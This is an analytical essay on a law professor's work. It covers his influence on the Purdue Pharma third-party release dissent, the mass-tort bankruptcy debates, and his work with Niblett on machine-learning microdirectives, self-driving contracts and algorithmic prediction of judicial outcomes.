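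### Where the opinions cite Casey

The University of Chicago Law School's *Theory in Practice* claims that Casey's scholarship "played a key role" in the decision. The opinions support a narrower claim, and the majority never cites him. Its two citations to "J. Macey" are to books by Jonathan Macey, a different professor.

The main text of Kavanaugh's dissent cites the Casey and Macey article twelve times, counting every "id." and "ibid." (legal shorthand for the source just cited). One citation is in the opening, where Kavanaugh calls Casey and Macey "leading scholars on bankruptcy". Nine are in the part on why mass-tort cases need releases, and two are in the account of the Sackler settlement. The part on what the statute means has none. The University of Chicago Law School says the dissent also extensively cited a brief that Casey and other scholars had filed, but the main text cites a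 law professors' brief, presumably that one, once.

Casey had a large part in the dissent's policy argument but no visible influence on the ruling. Gorsuch wrote that both sides of the policy debate might have a point but that Congress should settle it. If Kavanaugh's dissent had won one more vote, its reasoning would have been the Court's, and the school's claim would be easier to accept.

### The critics and Casey's replies

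Many of the critics' objections concern solvent defendants who benefit from someone else's bankruptcy. Ralph Brubaker, a bankruptcy scholar at the University of Illinois, argued in *Mandatory Aggregation of Mass Tort Litigation in Bankruptcy* (2022) that nonconsensual releases force victims to settle with a solvent defendant, with no right to opt out. In 1999 the Supreme Court had rejected a class-action settlement that would have done much the same for an asbestos company. Lindsey Simon, in *Bankruptcy Grifters* (2022), complained that such defendants get many of bankruptcy's benefits and few of its burdens.

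Other critics care more about the trial itself. In *Against Bankruptcy*, Gluck, Burch and Zimmerman (2024) argue that ordinary lawsuits have public benefits that a quick settlement loses. Lawyers get access to company documents, which can lead to new regulation, judges develop tort law, and juries hear from people who want their day in court. Some opioid victims had told the courts that a jury should judge the allegations against the Sacklers in an open trial.

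Casey and Macey reply that this misdescribes bankruptcy. Bankruptcy judges can order extensive disclosure and send test cases to trial, and victims vote on the result. They say more victims were heard in Purdue's bankruptcy than in most mass-tort cases. They also reject the idea that bankruptcy judges know only about efficiency, since most of the 612,561 bankruptcy petitions in 2020 came from individual consumers. Casey and Macey expect that any new system critics designed for mass claims would have bankruptcy's main features.

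This is a good answer if the alternative is multidistrict litigation, where few plaintiffs reach a jury either, but it does less to answer Brubaker's objection. A vote is a fair way to divide what a bankrupt company has left, because the voters all draw on the same limited fund. It's harder to see why the majority should be able to give up a dissenter's claim against a rich family that has not put all its assets into that fund. Casey and Macey's best response is that the fund is limited in practice, because creditors could never reach much of the Sacklers' money. That may well be true of the Sacklers, but it would need proof in each case.

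The protections for future victims also don't work quite as well as the reply suggests. In *Representing the Mass in Mass Tort Bankruptcy*, Francus (2026) studied how victims were represented in bankruptcies from 2013 to 2022. The committees representing current victims mostly worked well, but the bankrupt company usually chose the representative for future victims, and judges approved the choice even when others objected. Francus proposes that judges stop deferring to the company, which is the kind of change Casey and Macey favour.

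### Johnson & Johnson and the Texas two-step

The Sacklers sought releases through the bankruptcy of Purdue, which could not pay the claims against it. In a "Texas two-step", by contrast, a solvent company uses a Texas law to split in two, puts its injury liabilities into one of the new entities, and has only that entity file for bankruptcy.

In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson moved claims that its talc powder had caused cancer into a new entity, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy within days. In January 2023, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ordered the case dismissed because LTL had about $60 billion in support available from Johnson & Johnson and so was not in financial distress. LTL filed again in April, about two hours after the dismissal took effect, and a judge dismissed that case too.

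Casey and Macey object to the appeals court's requirement that financial distress be "imminent". They warn that it will create bad incentives, raise the cost of litigation and harm plaintiffs. A company that must wait until it is nearly ruined may spend money on lawyers and early verdicts that could have gone to later victims. It may also weaken itself to qualify. Before LTL's second filing, Johnson & Johnson replaced its funding promise with a less generous one.

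Even so, LTL is the hardest case for Casey and Macey's theory. The race to sue matters because early winners leave less for others, but Johnson & Johnson's shares were worth over $400 billion, as *The Mass Tort Claimants’ Bargain* points out, so a victim who won in 2022 was not taking money from one who would sue in 2030. The remaining reasons to use bankruptcy are the cost of thousands of trials, uneven verdicts and the difficulty of settling with people who are not yet ill. *Bankruptcy v. Multidistrict Litigation for Mass Torts* reports the critics' view that, without a limited fund to divide, binding unwilling victims endangers their rights to due process and a jury. Casey and Macey would have to answer that the savings are large enough to justify binding them, which is a weaker argument than the one from scarcity.

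### After the ruling

Kavanaugh doubted that Purdue could reach a new deal, and the company's side had called the hope "pure fantasy". The US Trustee had predicted that the Sacklers would pay to settle with most of the claimants even if they couldn't settle with all of them, which proved closer to what happened. In January 2025 the parties announced a settlement of about $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sacklers over fifteen years, and a bankruptcy judge approved a plan based on it that November. Victims who didn't agree to release the family kept the right to sue. But Kavanaugh had also warned of delay, and approval came almost seventeen months after the ruling.

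Gorsuch's opinion did not define consent or decide what would happen to plans already in operation. Judges soon disagreed about consent. Some in Texas continued to treat creditors as having agreed if they received a form and failed to opt out, while a Delaware judge held in September 2024 that silence was generally no longer enough. In May 2025 the appeals court in Philadelphia let stand the Boy Scouts' plan for victims of sexual abuse, which was already in operation.

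Johnson & Johnson tried a third talc bankruptcy in Texas, through an entity called Red River Talc. A judge rejected it in March 2025, finding that the voting was defective and that the plan included releases to which victims had not consented. The company said it would return to fighting the claims in court.

The ruling has had critics besides Casey. *The Supreme Court Sack[ler]s Third-Party Releases in Chapter 11* calls it too broad and predicts that it will make mass-tort reorganisations harder. Companies still seem willing to attempt them. Francus wrote in November 2026 that mass-tort bankruptcy was "back in vogue".

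Casey had also argued for the Purdue settlement in the Washington Post. After the ruling, he told the University of Chicago Law School that the case "did not end as I'd hoped". He found it rewarding that the justices had grappled with his arguments, and he said Congress might still take up the problem comprehensively.

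## The work with Anthony Niblett on machine learning and law

### How the collaboration began

Casey and Niblett were both Bigelow Fellows from 2009 to 2011. Niblett had taken a law degree in Melbourne and had just finished a doctorate in economics at Harvard. He moved to the University of Toronto when the fellowship ended. Their first joint article, in 2014, dealt with qui tam suits rather than technology. In a qui tam suit, a whistleblower sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of what the government recovers.

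Niblett was already studying judges statistically. The CV on the University of Toronto Faculty of Law website lists early articles on whether judges cherry-pick precedents and on inconsistent judicial behaviour. In March 2015 he gave a talk called "Teaching a Computer to Think Like a Lawyer", and that July he presented "The Death of Rules and Standards", written with Casey, at a conference in Rome. A working paper followed in November. A second joint article, "Self-Driving Laws", came out in 2016, and the journal version of the Rome paper in 2017. According to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's page *Anthony Niblett*, he is also a co-founder of Blue J, a start-up that uses AI to help tax and legal professionals.

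Either Casey or Niblett could have started the idea. The dates don't prove that it came from Niblett, and much of Casey's bankruptcy work is also about how much people can settle in advance and how much a judge must settle later.

### Rules, standards and what each costs

A rule is a law whose content lawmakers fix before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves a judge or official to decide the content afterwards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the classic economic comparison of the two. A rule takes a lot of work to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem and settle the answer in advance, but it is easy to follow and apply. A standard is easy to write, but every driver who wants to obey it and every judge who hears a case has to work out what it means.

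Suppose a rule costs $100 to write and $1 each time somebody uses it, while a standard costs $10 to write and $4 per use. Both cost $130 at 30 uses, and the rule is cheaper after that. It therefore makes sense to set a numerical limit for speeding, which comes up constantly, and to leave freak accidents to the general standard of negligence.

Rules also lead to mistakes. A speed limit of 55 forbids a careful driver to do 60 on an empty road and allows a careless one to do 50 in fog. Lawmakers could add separate limits for fog, ice and darkness, but each refinement takes more work to write and gives drivers more to remember. Kaplow treated a law's level of detail as independent of whether its content is set before or after people act.

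Machine learning could change these costs. If it cut the cost of writing the rule from 100 to 20, the rule would be cheaper from the fourth use onward. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2015), Casey and Niblett go further and predict that the trade-off will disappear, because a new form of law will give clear instructions like a rule and adapt to circumstances like a standard.

Casey (2017) brought the subject to a wider audience in *The Short Happy Life of Rules and Standards*, the Law School's annual Coase Lecture, which introduces students, staff and the public to law and economics. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he argued that the distinction between rules and standards lacks a coherent principle and that new lawmaking technology is making this more obvious.

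### From a goal to a microdirective

Casey and Niblett call the new form of law a microdirective. To replace a speed limit with one, the legislature would start with a goal instead of a number. Casey and Niblett (2019) point out in *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* that if the goal were only to minimise accidents, the algorithm would set the limit at zero. So the legislature has to say how much weight to give to travel time, accidents, fuel and pollution.

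A machine-learning system would then use data on past journeys and crashes to predict what would happen at each speed, given the road, the weather and the driver. Suppose the driver has ten miles to go, so driving at 60 miles per hour instead of 50 saves two minutes. If the legislature values a minute at 30 cents, the saving is worth 60 cents. On a dry morning, the system predicts that the extra speed would add 20 cents to the expected cost of crashes, so it sets the limit at 60. In fog, it predicts an extra $2 and sets the limit at 50.

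The last step is to tell the driver the limit. Nobody could memorise a limit for every combination of road, weather and driver, but the dashboard needs to show only the number that applies now, so the driver knows it in time to obey. Someone who has only a duty to drive reasonably may not find out what that required until a court decides.

Casey and Niblett see early versions of microdirectives at road junctions. A yield sign is a standard, a stop sign is a clumsy rule, and a traffic light comes closer to a microdirective, especially if it responds to traffic. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) gives another example, the takedown notice, which demands that a website remove copyrighted material. But such a notice normally arrives after somebody has posted the material, so it lacks the advance warning that makes the dashboard attractive.

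Under Kaplow's definitions, a microdirective is arguably a very complicated rule, because the driver learns its content before acting. Casey and Niblett would answer that the legislature enacts only a general goal, which looks like a standard. Both descriptions are defensible, but from the driver's point of view, only the standard seems to have disappeared.

### Self-driving contracts

People who write contracts face the same choice as lawmakers. A company can promise specific steps, or promise "reasonable efforts" and let a judge decide later what was reasonable. In *Self-Driving Contracts*, Casey and Niblett (2017) describe a third option. The parties agree on a goal and on how to share the gains, and an algorithm fills in the other terms as events unfold. Courts would still enforce the result, whereas "smart contracts" carry out their own terms automatically.

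In their main numerical example, a manufacturer can make desks for $500 each and a supplier can sell them for $1,000. The two sides agree to split the gain equally, so the price starts at $750. Then a wildfire destroys a large forest, which raises the cost of making each desk to $800. Under an ordinary contract, the manufacturer would lose $50 a desk and would want to renegotiate or break the contract. The self-driving contract raises the price to $900, which leaves each side with $100 a desk. If the cost rises above $1,000, the manufacturer no longer has to make the desks and pays the supplier compensation instead.

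Casey and Niblett concede that a traditional contract could cover a case this simple. The benefit would come from covering thousands of contingencies that nobody had time to write down.

The example also makes the job look easier than it is. If the manufacturer reported a cost of $900 and the system accepted it, the manufacturer would receive $950 for a desk that really cost $800. A buyer also often wants a fixed price so that the seller bears the risk of events such as a wildfire. Casey and Niblett have partial answers to both points. They expect independent firms to run the software and to use confidential cost data without revealing it, and they say the algorithm could allow for how the parties prefer to share risk. But the parties would have to state those preferences at the start, which brings back some of the negotiation that the contract was supposed to avoid.

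The article overlaps with Casey's theory of bankruptcy, in which people exploit gaps in contracts to extract money from one another. A self-driving contract would leave fewer gaps. Casey and Niblett compare it to a set of sealed envelopes, one for every possible event, with the answer already inside. Bankruptcy law would still be necessary. They mention lack of cash as one of the few remaining reasons somebody might break such a contract, and Chapter 11 is meant for companies that have run out of cash.

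By 2017 some contracts already adjusted their own prices. Car insurers offered devices that recorded how customers drove and changed the premium to match, and some dental insurers did the same with brushing. Casey and Niblett thought contracts would develop faster than public law, where microdirectives might be years away, partly because people are more suspicious of monitoring by the government. They called the effect on private contracts "immediate and certain". Their 2024 handbook chapter, *Self-Driving Contracts and AI*, had the subtitle "Present and Near Future", which suggests they still thought much of this development lay ahead.

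Casey and Niblett want courts to worry less about the terms an algorithm produces and more about who supplied it. Two large companies that hire a neutral supplier can mostly protect themselves. Consumers can't, because the business would probably write the code and hold all the data, and could hide bad terms from them. Casey and Niblett think this may call for regulation.

They also expect errors. One side might hack the software, or the parties might state their goal badly and get a result that neither wanted. They mention a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips turns everything in the universe into them. Courts would need a way to correct such mistakes, but Casey and Niblett would require strong evidence, because otherwise anyone who disliked a result could claim that the goal was wrong.

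### Predicting what judges would do

According to *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, a legislature that can't agree on a law's goal could train an algorithm on past judgments and adopt whatever it predicts judges would decide. This might suit the question of whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, where the law's purpose is hard to define but there are plenty of cases. The method needs a lot of litigation and a purpose that doesn't change over time. It could also stop the law from developing, since judges would have few new cases to decide.

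In a 2020 article on "robot judges", Casey and Niblett examined how such predictions would affect lawsuits. In 2021 they wrote about microdirectives in merger review, the process by which governments decide whether companies may combine. They developed the 2020 argument further in *Problems with Probability* (2023), which is about how a court should turn a prediction into a judgment.

In their example, a cyclist swerves to avoid a speeding delivery driver, is hurt, and sues the delivery company for $1 million. The company is liable if the driver was its employee. An algorithm trained on earlier cases estimates an 80 percent chance that a court would call him an employee. Civil courts usually decide by what is more likely than not, so the cyclist would seem to deserve to win.

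Casey and Niblett think that approach may be right for facts but is wrong for legal outcomes. If the question is whose number plate appears in a blurry photograph, there is a true answer, and 80 percent measures how sure the court can be of it. If the question is whether the driver was an employee, 80 percent means judges would say yes in 80 out of 100 such cases. There may be no correct answer beyond that, because the other 20 could have gone to judges with different views.

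A court that turned every prediction above 50 percent into a win would decide all 100 cases for the cyclist. The two sides might now settle for about $800,000, but under the new system they would settle for nearly $1 million. Someone with a 20 percent chance of winning $1 million now has a claim worth roughly $200,000, but would get nothing under the new system. A company facing 100 such claims would save about $20 million without being any more careful.

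Casey and Niblett also find drawbacks in the alternatives, and say that a human judge is needed to turn the probabilities into decisions. The article discloses that Niblett co-founded Blue J, a legal-prediction company. Having founded such a company gives him a reason to oversell predictions, so the warning against the simplest way of using them counts in the article's favour.

This revises some of the earlier optimism. In 2019 Casey and Niblett wrote that copying past judges would entrench existing practice while making it more consistent. They later argued that consistency can itself change the law, because the minority of cases that used to go the other way no longer do. They didn't abandon microdirectives, however. The problem arises when a court converts predicted judgments into real ones, which a legislature that chose its own goal for speed limits would not have to do.

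### Objections to automated law

Speed limits are a favourable example because officials can measure minutes and crashes, but the right limit still depends on the weight given to each. If the legislature in the earlier illustration had valued a minute at $1.20 instead of 30 cents, the two minutes would have been worth $2.40, and the limit in fog would have been 60. Legislators who would never agree on the value of a minute can still agree on 55 miles per hour for different reasons.

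Casey and Niblett see the need to state a goal as partly an advantage, and suggest that a law with no identifiable purpose may not be legitimate. But they say that disagreement about goals is likely to be the biggest obstacle to personalised law. Their example is criminal sentencing, where retribution and deterrence call for different information and lead to different sentences. This is a large concession, because plenty of other laws are compromises between people who want different things, and in those areas the old rules and standards would probably survive.

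Biased data is a particular danger when an algorithm learns from judges' decisions. Combining many judges' decisions smooths out individual quirks, but Casey and Niblett acknowledge that if most of the judges were harsher towards one group, the algorithm would be too. They are more hopeful about algorithms that predict events. They cite research on bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which suggested that better predictions of who would flee or commit another crime could reduce crime, detention and racial disparities together. That helps their case, but records of events can also be biased. Data on reoffending usually come from arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

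Frank Pasquale, a law professor who counts Casey and Niblett among the "legal futurists", has an objection that better data would not resolve. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), he argues that a person responsible for a legal decision must give reasons for it in ordinary language. For example, a red-light camera might impose a fine that nobody can appeal and take the money straight from the driver's bank account. No official's bias affects that particular fine, but somebody wrote the program, and the driver has nobody to question. Pasquale is happy for a chatbot to issue fishing licences, but he generally prefers software that helps lawyers to software that replaces them.

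Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Casey and Niblett, who want lawmakers to choose the goal openly and in advance, and who also note that officials who decide afterwards can use their discretion to punish people they dislike. But Pasquale has a good point about the individual driver. A legislative debate about the value of a minute won't explain why the dashboard showed 50 on a particular evening, or help a driver who thinks the system mistook spray for fog. Somebody would have to hear that complaint and decide whether the driver had acted reasonably, which would mean applying a standard again.

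In *Law's Algorithm*, John McGinnis and Steve Wasick expect similar technology but draw nearly the opposite conclusion about the form of law, arguing that computation favours standards. The main drawback of a standard is that people can't easily tell what it requires, and computers are making this easier. In the earlier cost illustration, if legal prediction cut the cost of using a standard from 4 to 1.5, the rule would become cheaper after 180 uses instead of 30.

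*Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, a summary of their argument in Law & Liberty, uses the example of Montana, which once replaced its speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The state's supreme court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of what it required. An app could provide that notice by predicting what speed a court would consider reasonable, given the road, the weather and the time of day.

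The driver would see about the same number as under a microdirective, but it would only be a forecast. A judge could still listen to the driver's reasons and adapt the law to new circumstances, but a driver who obeyed the app could still lose in court. McGinnis and Wasick's version keeps more of what Pasquale wants to protect and doesn't require the legislature to agree on any weights, so it seems the more plausible future for laws whose purpose people dispute. It could still slow the development of the law, because if the app were accurate, few drivers would go to court and judges would have little new to decide.
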